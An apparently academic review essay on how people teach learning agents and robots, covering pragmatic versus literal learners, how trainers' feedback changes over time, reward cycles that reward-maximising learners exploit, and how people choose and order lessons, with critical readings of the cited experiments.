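The human gives up 0.02 on the demonstration to gain 4.1 afterwards. This works even though the robot interprets the demonstration literally, assuming that the human is maximising the value of the two items. The robot's conclusion is slightly false, but it leads to the better action. Making one of each is the human's best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone who only wanted the most valuable pair would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

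In simulations on a grid, an optimal demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator visited a second good spot as well. Across 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations. The demonstrators were programs. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people could find near-optimal demonstration easier than optimal teaching, which also requires thinking about how the robot learns.

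### When the teacher isn't sending a message

The main objection to pragmatic learners is that they may be wrong about how a person teaches. Suppose a literal teacher happens to take the path even though the lawn is allowed. A dog that has carried its reasoning about the teacher to the limit becomes certain that the lawn is off limits. If its teachers were all literal, the dog would be wrong after one in three walks on the path.

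Milli and Dragan compare the four possible pairings. Suppose that after the demonstration the dog can earn 2 by taking the path, or cross the lawn for 8 if it is open and 0 if it is not. After a walk on the path, the literal dog crosses, because 8 × 1/3 is more than 2. The pragmatic dog after one round of reasoning stays on the path, because 8 × 1/5 is less than 2. Their average earnings are:

| | Pedagogic teacher | Literal teacher |
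|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic dog | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| Literal dog | 4 | 4 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings of teacher and learner rank in the same order, allowing for ties, in every game where both sides receive the same payoff. A pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher does best, followed by a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher, a literal learner with a literal teacher, and a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher. This order follows because each learner is the best response to the teacher it expects, and a pedagogic teacher does at least as well as a literal one when the learner is literal.

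The theorem shows that the literal learner is safer in the worst case, but a pragmatic learner can still do better on average. In the garden, the pragmatic dog earns more on average if over two thirds of teachers are pedagogic.

Milli and Dragan tested the idea on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. There were three colours, and each was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. One group was paid only for their own points. The other group was told that a learner would see their demonstration, and was also paid for the learner's points. Milli and Dragan then used programs to infer which of the eight possible sets of rules applied.

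The pragmatic program did worst with people who weren't trying to teach, as the theorem predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal program with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations with ideal pedagogic teachers, the pragmatic program had done better than the literal one.

Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of people, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal program's barely changed. The pragmatic program should still have been more accurate, so people must also have behaved in ways that the model doesn't capture.

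Giving the pragmatic program a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help. Milli and Dragan use an example with nine observations and two candidate models to show that better prediction can even make inference worse. The first model makes the observations four times as likely as the second does, but it gives the correct hypotheses a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second value.) Their example depends on treating two hypotheses as equally likely when one of them produced six of the nine observations. With a prior that matched those proportions, the first model would do better at both prediction and inference. The general point still holds, because a model can improve by predicting details of behaviour that have no bearing on the goal.

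### Users who steer the system

People may also give answers that are false at face value to influence what a system does next. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that picks its own questions and receives yes-or-no answers. In one example, the learner asks about an option with a 6% chance of a reward. A teacher who reports the outcome will almost certainly answer no, but one who plans a step ahead answers yes, because this makes the learner more likely to try a much better option nearby.

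Peltola and colleagues simulated 100 searches for a target word among 100 words, with 30 questions each. Teachers who chose their answers to steer the learner helped even when the learner took the answers literally, and helped more when the learner expected steering. But when the teacher only reported outcomes, a learner that expected steering did much worse than a literal one. They therefore built a third learner that estimates how much the teacher is steering. With either kind of teacher, it performed about as well as a learner with the correct assumption.

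Ten students and researchers then tried two of the systems, one literal and one that estimated the amount of steering. Each participant helped both systems find 20 target words, answering up to 15 questions per word about whether another word was relevant. The order was random, participants didn't know which system they were using, and both systems started from the same question. The system that estimated steering found more relevant words on average, and the difference was significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions.

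This result from a small study is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the participants were steering. The second system may have better handled some other feature of their answers, such as a tendency to say yes to loosely related words.

### Inferring how the other party teaches or learns

A learner that is unsure how someone teaches can estimate this along with the goal. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the robot a joint belief over the target θ and the teaching strategy φ. After seeing the person take action u in situation x, it updates

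b(θ, φ) ← b(θ, φ) · P(u | x, θ, φ), rescaled to sum to 1

In one example, a person teaches a robot which screws count as short by pointing to one short screw at a time. Some people point to a screw near the boundary, and others pick any short screw. A single choice could fit either strategy, but several screws of nearly the same length suggest that the person is marking the boundary. With simulated users, the robot that inferred the strategy made fewer errors than robots that assumed one. Even when 90% of users marked the boundary, it overtook a robot that assumed they all did, although it had started by treating the two strategies as equally likely.

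Losey and O'Malley also reverse the roles, so that the robot teaches and infers how a person learns. In their example, a robot arm shows a person whether it is heading for a cup or a plate. Some people learn more from exaggerated movements, while others learn more from direct ones. In simulation, after about five steps, the robot taught as well as one that knew each person's learning strategy. However, it could read the simulated person's exact beliefs after every movement, which no real robot can do.

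In a larger simulation, the robot inferred rewards from demonstrations that were biased towards high-reward or low-reward states. It performed better when it inferred this bias than when it assumed either extreme, but Losey and O'Malley didn't compare it with the usual method, which assumes unbiased demonstrations. They also assume that each person's strategy stays constant and that the robot can't influence it. These assumptions rule out co-adaptation, although they suggest that the robot could forget old evidence or model how strategies change.

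A learner can also misinterpret verbal advice if it misjudges how far ahead the speaker is thinking. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated speakers who advise a listener on picking mushrooms. Speakers who considered only the patch in view often named a mushroom to pick or exaggerated the value of a feature, while those who considered future patches described features truthfully. A pragmatic listener that wrongly assumed the speaker was considering future patches overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. Inferring how far ahead the speaker was thinking reduced this risk.

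### Conventions that belong to one pair

Mutual reasoning can't give a signal a meaning if nothing favours one meaning over another. If both examples fit both hypotheses equally well, the learner's belief in each hypothesis stays at 50%, however many rounds of reasoning follow. A teacher and a dog can still learn through practice that one whistle means "path" and two mean "lawn", but another pair could just as easily settle on the reverse.

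Yang and colleagues calculate that a teacher and learner who use opposite codes never succeed, while a learner that guesses between two hypotheses is right half the time. A dog that has perfectly learned one owner's whistles could therefore do worse with a new owner than an untrained dog. CIRL's optimal policies avoid this problem only on the assumption that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

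The experiments above offer only indirect evidence about new partners. Peltola and colleagues' system worked for ten people after one practice round each, which suggests that a system that makes a general allowance for steering can work with new people without a shared history. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic program used settings chosen to match the participants as a group, and it still misinterpreted many of them. Neither study let a pair develop its own conventions and then replaced one partner. Mirsky and colleagues recommend testing an agent's model of its partner over time and with different partners.

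## Experiments on how people change their feedback as the agent improves

As a person trains an agent, the agent improves, while the trainer grows tired, gets used to the controls and forms a picture of how the agent learns. Any of these changes could affect the trainer's feedback. The earliest studies recorded what trainers did in ordinary sessions. Later studies fixed the agent's behaviour in advance, which makes it easier to tell why the feedback changed.

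### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The trainers could teach it only by using the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, which they could do at any moment. Sophie learned from these rewards by Q-learning. All but one of the trainers succeeded.

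On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they stopped punishing because it produced no visible reaction.

Many trainers also used rewards to point out what Sophie should do next. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf isn't progress on the task, so the reward presumably meant "use this". But the algorithm credited the reward to Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just put the bowl back on the shelf, a reward meant to get Sophie to pick it up would have reinforced putting it down.

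Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. They had expected trainers to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. In interviews, trainers said they gave more feedback because they had come to realise it was helping, even though Sophie rarely reacted at once. Many also tried rewarding specific objects early on, but stopped after correctly noticing that these rewards had no special effect. The algorithm treated all rewards alike.

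These trainers revised their methods after watching the robot, Sophie. The study can't show how much of the change was a response to Sophie's improvement, because Sophie's skill and the trainers' understanding improved at the same time. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

### Trainers who use silence

A trainer may convey information to the learner even by giving no feedback. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues studied this with a virtual dog that had to chase rats off a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran to one of the four edges. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Across the first two studies, 105 people completed 227 sessions, which fell into four types.

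| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a mistake | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

Some of these participants came from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common advice. When Loftin and colleagues recruited people online regardless of dog-training experience, 151 of 178 sessions with the dog were balanced and 25 were reward-focused.

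Most trainers kept to one strategy. In the first study, they used the same strategy in both halves of 84.7% of sessions. Ten of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused ended balanced, and four of the 71 that began balanced ended reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog is mostly right, trainers start to single out its mistakes for punishment. The evidence for this is weak. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur by chance almost one time in five. In the second study, two sessions switched each way. The classification can also exaggerate small changes, since a trainer who punishes 45% of mistakes in the first half and 55% in the second counts as having switched.

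Some trainers said they deliberately changed how they gave feedback. One let mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned what to do. Another began by rewarding every correct response and later rewarded only some of them at random. For both trainers, silence meant "wrong" early in training but could follow a correct action later.

### How SABL interprets silence

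In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues describe a learner called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) that draws conclusions from silence. It assumes that the trainer has one correct action in mind for each situation and misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent after a fraction μ₊ of the actions that look correct and a fraction μ₋ of those that look wrong, so

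P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9 is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. Suppose a dog initially assigns each of four edges a 25% probability of being correct, then runs to one and gets no feedback. By Bayes' rule, its belief that this edge was correct falls to 5%. If the trainer were punishment-focused, with the two fractions reversed, the same silence would raise the belief to 67%. With a balanced trainer, it would stay at 25%. An explicit reward raises it to 86% in all three cases.

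SABL must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, whereas a second version, I-SABL, infers it from how the trainer responds in situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the correct action. With human trainers, I-SABL learned the right response to all 12 starting points in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a SABL learner that assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence. In a separate comparison, SABL learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as a numerical reward. That version of SABL also ignored silence, so its advantage must have come from treating feedback as evidence about which action is correct.

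A wrong assumption about what a trainer's silence means can prevent learning. In simulations on a larger grid, a SABL learner set up for a punishment-focused trainer but paired with a reward-focused one failed in most runs. I-SABL would usually avoid this error, but it treats the trainer's strategy as fixed for the whole session. If the trainer gradually changed what silence means, I-SABL would fit one compromise strategy to all of the training. Loftin and colleagues leave modelling such changes to future work.

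### Why feedback tapers

Sophie's trainers gave more feedback over time, but other studies have found the opposite. Loftin and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Knox and colleagues in which trainers' feedback became less frequent. Possible explanations are fatigue, policy-dependent feedback, and satisfaction, meaning that trainers saw no need to comment on behaviour the agent had mastered. Knox and colleagues also found that forcing the agent to make mistakes could increase feedback again, which counts against fatigue as the whole explanation but fits the other two.

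Under the advantage formula, praise should eventually taper to zero. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), had 41 people train a virtual dog whose improvement was scripted. The dog learned to follow a path to a house and then did so perfectly for seven consecutive simulated days. On the feedback scale, "good dog" counted as 0.5 and treats as 1. Rewards for correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day, but were still about 0.43 on the day after the perfect run.

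These trainers noticed that the dog had learned. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated with its true ability at 0.93. They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.49. A shorter version of the experiment with 37 people gave similar figures of 0.95 and 0.44, although *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had reported 0.85 for improvement from the same experiment. If the lower figures are right, trainers who try to reward improvement have only a rough estimate of it.

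### The same step after three histories

A stronger test is to show trainers the same action after different histories. MacGlashan and colleagues did this with the task that the garden example is based on. They told each participant that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching its goal, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the forbidden cells, alright dogs took the long way round, and good dogs took the shortest clean path. In the first two of three training episodes, the dog kept to its usual route whatever feedback it received. In the third, every dog took the long way round.

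The crucial measurement was the feedback participants gave on the first step of the third episode, using a slider from −50 to 50 with labels that included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. The table compares their responses with the advantage formula's predictions for the garden, where the three routes are worth 0, 4 and 6 and each dog always takes its usual route.

| Dog's usual route | Predicted advantage of the step | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
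|---|---|---|---|
| Through the flowers ("bad") | +4 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Long loop ("alright") | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Clean path ("good") | −2 | −10.8 | −18 |

The predictions and the slider use different units, so only the signs and the order are comparable. All three groups' responses differed significantly from zero, and responses to the bad dog differed from responses to each of the other two (p < 0.01).

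Fatigue can't explain this result, since all three groups had already trained the dog for two episodes. Satisfaction might explain why trainers gave no feedback, but not why they scolded the dog. The result is also a problem for learners such as SABL, which assume that whether an action is correct doesn't depend on what the learner usually does. SABL would treat the praise for the bad dog's step as strong evidence that the long loop was the goal.

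The advantage formula does better, but it is only roughly right. It predicts a response of about zero when an alright dog behaves as usual, but people scolded it. It also predicts the harshest response after a good history, but the mean response was harshest after an alright one. The difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the reversal may be noise, though the scolding of the alright dog is harder to dismiss as noise.

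People may be judging the dog partly against the goal and partly against its habits. If the standard lies halfway between the dog's usual route and the best route, the step scores +1 for the bad dog, −1 for the alright dog and −2 for the good dog. These scores have the right signs, but the good dog's lapse is still the worst. Perhaps trainers forgave a good dog its first lapse and lost patience with an alright dog that had ignored their feedback twice. Their feedback would then depend on the dog's history as well as its current policy. The experiment can't separate the two, because trainers knew the dog's policy only from its history. The labels may also have mattered, since someone told that a dog is "bad" may expect less of it.

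A halfway standard changes only the baseline, so it wouldn't break the convergence theorem for COACH's basic update. But the theorem requires the differences between the scores of different actions to be correct, and MacGlashan and colleagues measured feedback on only one action, so their data can't show whether people meet that requirement. Responses also varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points, and the low mean after a bad history implies that some trainers scolded even the dog with that history.

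### A loop that pays

Feedback that responds to the learner's progress can still fail as a reward to maximise. Ho and colleagues distinguish between using rewards as incentives, which assumes the learner will try to collect as much as possible, and using them as messages about whether an action was correct. These two uses have different effects when a learner can return to where it started.

Their task used a grid of three tiles by three. From the bottom left corner, a path led two tiles up and then two tiles right to a house. The other four tiles were garden. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each correct step along the path and for leaving the garden, −0.5 for each step that lands in the garden, and +1 for entering the house. The dog can then do this:

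| Step | Where the dog lands | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | Path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right | Path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down | Garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down | Garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | Path, back at the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it began with a net reward of 1, and can go round again. Researchers call this loop a positive reward cycle. Walking straight to the house gives a reward of 2.5 but ends the day. With a discount factor of 0.95, looping forever is worth about 3.7 and going straight home about 2.3, so a reward-maximising dog never goes home. With a factor of 0.9, going home is slightly better. A learner that treats each reward as a message learns the correct route from the same feedback.

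When 39 people gave feedback on isolated steps by 24 different dogs, their scores around this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of them created at least one loop with a positive total. Most could have foreseen the problem, since 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. One group of 16 trainers tended to reward any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn a positive total just by walking back and forth.

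Exact advantage feedback would not produce such a loop. In a deterministic task without discounting, the advantage of a step is r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the task reward for that step. Around a closed loop the V terms cancel, leaving only the total task reward, which is −22 given the garden's −1 per step and −8 per flower cell. A trainer who followed the formula would therefore give negative total feedback for every such loop, as long as their view of the learner stayed the same.

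### Whether trainers corrected the loop

As trainers taper their feedback, the dog gains less total reward from going round the loop. In the scripted experiments, the dog went round the loop once after it had mastered the task. The feedback for that circuit totaled +0.67 after two perfect days and +0.19 after seven, and the second total was not significantly different from zero. But these trainers were responding to a dog that had learned the task, and a dog that exploits the loop never learns it.

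Ho and colleagues ran three experiments in which 180 people each trained a live learning algorithm for ten days of at most ten steps each. Some of the algorithms maximised reward and others treated feedback as messages. Trainers in every condition taught the agent to stay on the path. Trainers whose agents treated feedback as messages could teach the whole task, but those with reward-maximising agents mostly couldn't, because the agents kept collecting praise along the way.

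The trainers didn't correct this exploitation. They praised the exploiting learners no less for intermediate steps than they praised the others. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more praise to learners that planned ahead, which are the best at exploiting loops. The task was teachable, since a simulated trainer that punished backward steps and rewarded only reaching the house could teach every algorithm in the time allowed. Trainers did no better when the learner was presented as a four-year-old child instead of a dog.

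Sophie's trainers stopped using object rewards when they saw no effect, so people can drop a method that fails. Praise for walking along the path may be harder to give up because it works at first. Ten short days may also have been too few for trainers to work out what was going wrong.

People do much better with short-sighted learners. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to teach Q-learners to walk along a row of four tiles to a door. They proved that an ideal teacher who can see inside the learner needs the same expected number of steps, about 11 in this task, whatever the learner's discount factor and learning rate. Any difference in how well people teach these learners therefore reflects what people assume about them. A learner that gives little weight to future rewards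 and a lot to the latest feedback has little reason to go round a loop, and people taught such learners relatively efficiently, though they still fell short of the ideal.

People also interpret punishment as a message when they are the ones being punished. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicates a message.

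### Comparing ratings only within five seconds

If a trainer's standard changes during a session, a reward model fitted to the whole session learns from ratings that aren't comparable. This matters for GUIDE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. In GUIDE, a person watches an agent and continuously rates it between −1 and 1, and the agent learns from these ratings together with the task's own sparse rewards. After the person leaves, a model fitted to their ratings provides the feedback instead.

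Suppose an agent has to find a treasure. Early in training, the trainer rates searching at 0.6 and standing still at 0.2. Later, the trainer has higher standards and rates them at 0 and −0.4. Searching is rated 0.4 higher in both periods. But the agent mostly stands still early on and mostly searches later, so 90% of the ratings for standing still come from the lenient period and 90% of those for searching come from the strict one. The average rating is therefore 0.14 for standing still and 0.06 for searching, and a model fitted to these averages would wrongly favour standing still.

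*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) avoids this by comparing only ratings given close together in time. It divides the feedback into overlapping windows of ten ratings, each about five seconds long, and turns every pair within a window into a preference for the clip with the higher rating. Pairs that differ by less than 5% of the rating range count as ties. A reward model fitted to these preferences then guides further training. In the treasure example, every comparison within a window would favour searching, because the trainer rated both clips by the same standard. The method removes the effect of a standard that shifts over minutes, but not of one that depends on the situation, such as when a trainer expects more once the treasure is in view.

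Ji and Chen reused GUIDE's recordings of 50 people rather than recruiting new trainers. Each person had guided an agent for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two search games. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games. With ratings from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. A second version of Pref-GUIDE, in which the 50 reward models vote on each comparison, did best in every game. In both search games, it also outperformed rewards that experts had designed by hand.

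Ji and Chen attribute the inconsistency in the ratings to shifting standards. Their main evidence is a plot that places similar clips of behaviour near each other and colours each clip by its rating. Neighbouring clips often have very different colours, which shows that people rated similar behaviour inconsistently. But a trainer who had a fixed standard and rated with random errors would produce the same pattern. Separating drift from noise would require checking whether ratings of similar clips differ more when they were given further apart in time.

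An ablation gives better evidence of drift. Ji and Chen removed the time windows and compared ratings from anywhere in the session, and the resulting agents did worse. If each rating contained only independent random error, comparisons between distant ratings would be as reliable as comparisons between close ones. The drop in performance therefore suggests that something in the ratings changed slowly, but the cause could as easily be attention or fatigue as a response to the agent's progress.

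## Experiments on how people choose and order lessons

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked people to teach a threshold on a line. Two examples right next to the threshold, one on each side, are enough to locate it, but none of the participants relied on them.

### Clear cases first

Khan and colleagues asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs of objects along a ruler from least to most graspable and wrote a yes-or-no label on the back of each. They then showed the robot as few photographs as they thought necessary, about eight on average. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. Nobody began near the boundary between graspable and not graspable, and most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear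 examples.

Fourteen people started with the extremes and worked inwards from both sides, and another 14 went along the ruler from one end towards the other. These counts are approximate, because the classification depended mainly on whether a person's first two cards had different labels. Three people showed only graspable objects, and all three were in the group allowed to talk freely to the robot. Khan and colleagues report this as a significant effect (p = 0.04), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p ≈ 0.23.

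Their explanation for starting with extremes is that people expect a learner to notice many features of an object, most of them irrelevant. Suppose the robot picks a rule at random from those that fit the examples so far, and each rule is a threshold on a single feature. The relevant feature runs from 0 to 1 with the true boundary at 0.5. The teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b, and c is the sum of the gaps between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. The robot's expected error is then

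[(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

With ten features, c is 3 on average. Two examples right at the boundary leave an error of 50%, no better than guessing, because almost every rule that still fits the labels uses an irrelevant feature. Examples at the two extremes leave an error of about 44%. As the lesson goes on, an irrelevant feature becomes unlikely to fit all the labels, so c shrinks and the best pair of examples moves closer to the boundary.

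| Examples shown, including this pair | Average c | Best positive example | Best negative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

This makes the inward strategy reasonable for a teacher who wants the lowest error after every pair, rather than the shortest complete lesson. It doesn't show that participants reasoned this way, or explain what the other 17 people did. The model also predicts that people would start at the boundary if the objects had no irrelevant features, a prediction Khan and colleagues left for a later experiment.

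The robot never learned anything and only followed movement in the room with its gaze, so the people who worked inwards were following a plan or responding to a learner they imagined, rather than to real progress.

### Teaching to instructions

Instructions can change how people teach. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports four online experiments in which some participants taught a simulated agent however they liked and others received instructions based on teaching theory. In two of the experiments, the agent had to learn which features an object must have to belong to a category.

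Suppose a garden path is safe only if it is dry, wide and lit, and three other yes-or-no features don't matter. The shortest lesson has five examples: one safe path, then another safe path with all three irrelevant features reversed, then three unsafe paths that each fail only one requirement, a different one each time. People often didn't produce lessons like this unprompted, but the instructions improved their teaching substantially.

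In the other two experiments, the learner gave each new case the label of the most similar example it had stored. Instructions to choose borderline cases, rather than the clear ones Khan and colleagues' participants began with, again improved people's teaching. People can therefore set aside their habit of preferring clear cases.

The alternative is to build the learner around people's teaching habits. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, by giving example strings. They gave their examples in clusters, which can make learning much easier for a program designed to use that structure.

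### Curricula for a virtual dog

In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) studied how people choose training tasks and how a learner can use those choices. A virtual dog had to learn the command "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three objects. Participants could prepare it with a curriculum, which was any sequence of tasks from a library of 16 simpler or similar layouts. The library offered 94 combinations of layout and command but excluded the target command. A program then trained the dog on each task with praise and punishment, and the researchers judged each curriculum by how much of this feedback the dog needed.

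Eighty online workers each produced a first and a final curriculum, for a total of 160, with an average of 3.4 tasks per curriculum. They favoured tasks that taught part of the target. In 72.5% of their curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or the yellow room, compared with 55.8% of randomly generated curricula. They also tended to pick the simplest layouts, with one relevant idea each, and the layouts most like the final house. Reversing the on-screen order of the library did not significantly change these choices.

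It is less clear whether people went from easy to hard. Peng and colleagues believe that savvy participants added one complication at a time, but their counts show which layouts people included, not the order they put them in.

After training on the curricula, the dog needed less feedback to learn the target task than it did from scratch. When feedback given during the curriculum was also counted, people's curricula reduced the total only if the simulated trainer made no mistakes and didn't limit its feedback according to the dog's uncertainty. Compared with random curricula, people's curricula reduced the feedback needed for the target task but increased the total.

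The human curricula's advantage over random ones may come partly from their length. The random set had equal numbers of curricula with one, two, three and four tasks, an average of 2.5. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, longer random curricula always left less to learn on the target task. The content of the lessons also mattered. Human curricula with more commands about the bag or the yellow room needed less feedback, both for the target task and in total.

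Peng and colleagues then changed the learner to account for this habit. The new version tracks which concepts came up most often in the curriculum and, at the final house, gives interpretations containing them a higher starting probability. If ten interpretations would otherwise be equally likely and two contain the favoured concepts, those two rise from 10% to 18% each and the other eight fall to 8% each. With this change, the dog needed less feedback to learn the target from people's curricula under all three simulated trainers. However, Peng and colleagues tested the change on the same curricula it was based on, so they haven't shown that it would work as well with new teachers. It could also mislead the dog if a teacher spent most of the lesson on a difficult side issue.

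### What kind of learner people expect

Chuang and colleagues used a four-tile task to study people's assumptions about learners. The teacher has to train a dog to go home from every tile, but the dog starts next to the door, so if it goes home it never visits the other tiles. The teacher therefore has to discourage the correct action first, by scolding the dog for going home or praising it for leaving, and reverse the lesson once the dog reaches the far end.

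Each participant trained three dogs, with at most 40 steps per dog and feedback between −1 and 1. The Q-learners all had a learning rate of 0.9, so each new experience almost replaced the old estimate. Two other learners ignored future rewards and kept a sum or an average of all past feedback on each step. The ranges below cover both participants who could preview how their feedback would change the dog's preferences and those who couldn't. The preview made no significant difference to success.

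| Learner | Discount factor | Dogs that learned the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learner | 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learner | 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learner | 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Sums past feedback | None | 30–33% |
| Averages past feedback | None | 26–27% |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a student who cares only about immediate feedback and responds to it strongly. However, the limited range of the feedback slider could also explain the evidence on discounting. Their proof that an ideal teacher finds all these learners equally easy to teach assumes that feedback can be any size, but participants' slider stopped at −1. For a dog with a discount factor of 0.9, stepping onto a tile it values at 2 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8 even with the harshest scolding. Some far-sighted dogs may therefore have been hard to correct whatever the teacher assumed.

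The study didn't vary the Q-learners' learning rate, so it can't be used to estimate the rate that people expect. It does allow one indirect comparison, because the averaging learner is equivalent to a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate that falls with each visit. People succeeded with it about half as often as with the fast version. After two scoldings of −1 and one praise of +1, the fast learner values the step at +0.8, while the averaging learner values it at −0.33. A learner that forgets quickly is better suited to a lesson in which earlier feedback has to be reversed, and people might do better with a slower learner in a task that never requires a reversal.

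Successful participants took 21 to 25 steps, compared with an average of 11 for the ideal teacher. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Chuang and colleagues discarded every dog that learned in fewer than 11 steps, about 9% of the total, reasoning that the teacher had been lucky or had misunderstood the goal. The ideal teacher's average must include some runs that short.

The order of the feedback was essential. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback each participant had given for a particular step, then used it to train 1,000 simulated dogs per participant. None of the dogs learned the task. People were therefore changing their response to the same step at useful moments, though a teacher who had planned from the start to scold first and praise later would produce the same result.

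### Revising the lesson after seeing the result

Few experiments let a learner's real progress shape the next lesson. Peng and colleagues came close, since participants watched the dog train on their curriculum and then had to revise it at least once. But they pooled the first and final versions when measuring quality, so their results don't show whether watching the dog led to better lessons.

In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2022), users inspected the agent's progress at ten points during training and made the task easier, harder or left it unchanged. In one task, the agent had to get over a wall. It could jump a low wall, but to clear a high one it first had to find a block and climb on it. An automatic schedule that raised the wall at fixed intervals kept the agent on low walls for so long that it failed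 to adapt when it needed the block.

Two users' curricula beat this schedule, which took no account of the agent's progress. One of them also clearly beat training on the full task from the start, while the other only matched it. The comparison supports responding to the agent's progress, but it is little evidence of whether people do this better than an algorithm would. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they had very few users.

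In a larger study, *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), 16 people taught a robot arm to move a carton from a box to a shelf by guiding the arm by hand. The robot had to put the carton down halfway and grip it again from the side. With one method, participants demonstrated the whole task in one go and could correct the robot while it ran. With the other, they marked stopping points, let the robot replay the segments it had learned, and taught again from where it went wrong. One participant let the robot run about halfway, found there were too few stopping points to fix the fault, and retaught everything after the first two steps.

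Ten people did better with segments, five did better with the whole task, and one did equally well with both. A split of ten to five would arise by chance about 30% of the time, and the average scores didn't differ significantly. Several participants liked being able to keep the parts that already worked, while others liked the simplicity of one continuous movement. Five said they had trouble correcting only the faulty part when the task wasn't divided. Each person had about half an hour with the two methods, and Ajanović and colleagues call for longer studies of how teaching strategies change with experience.

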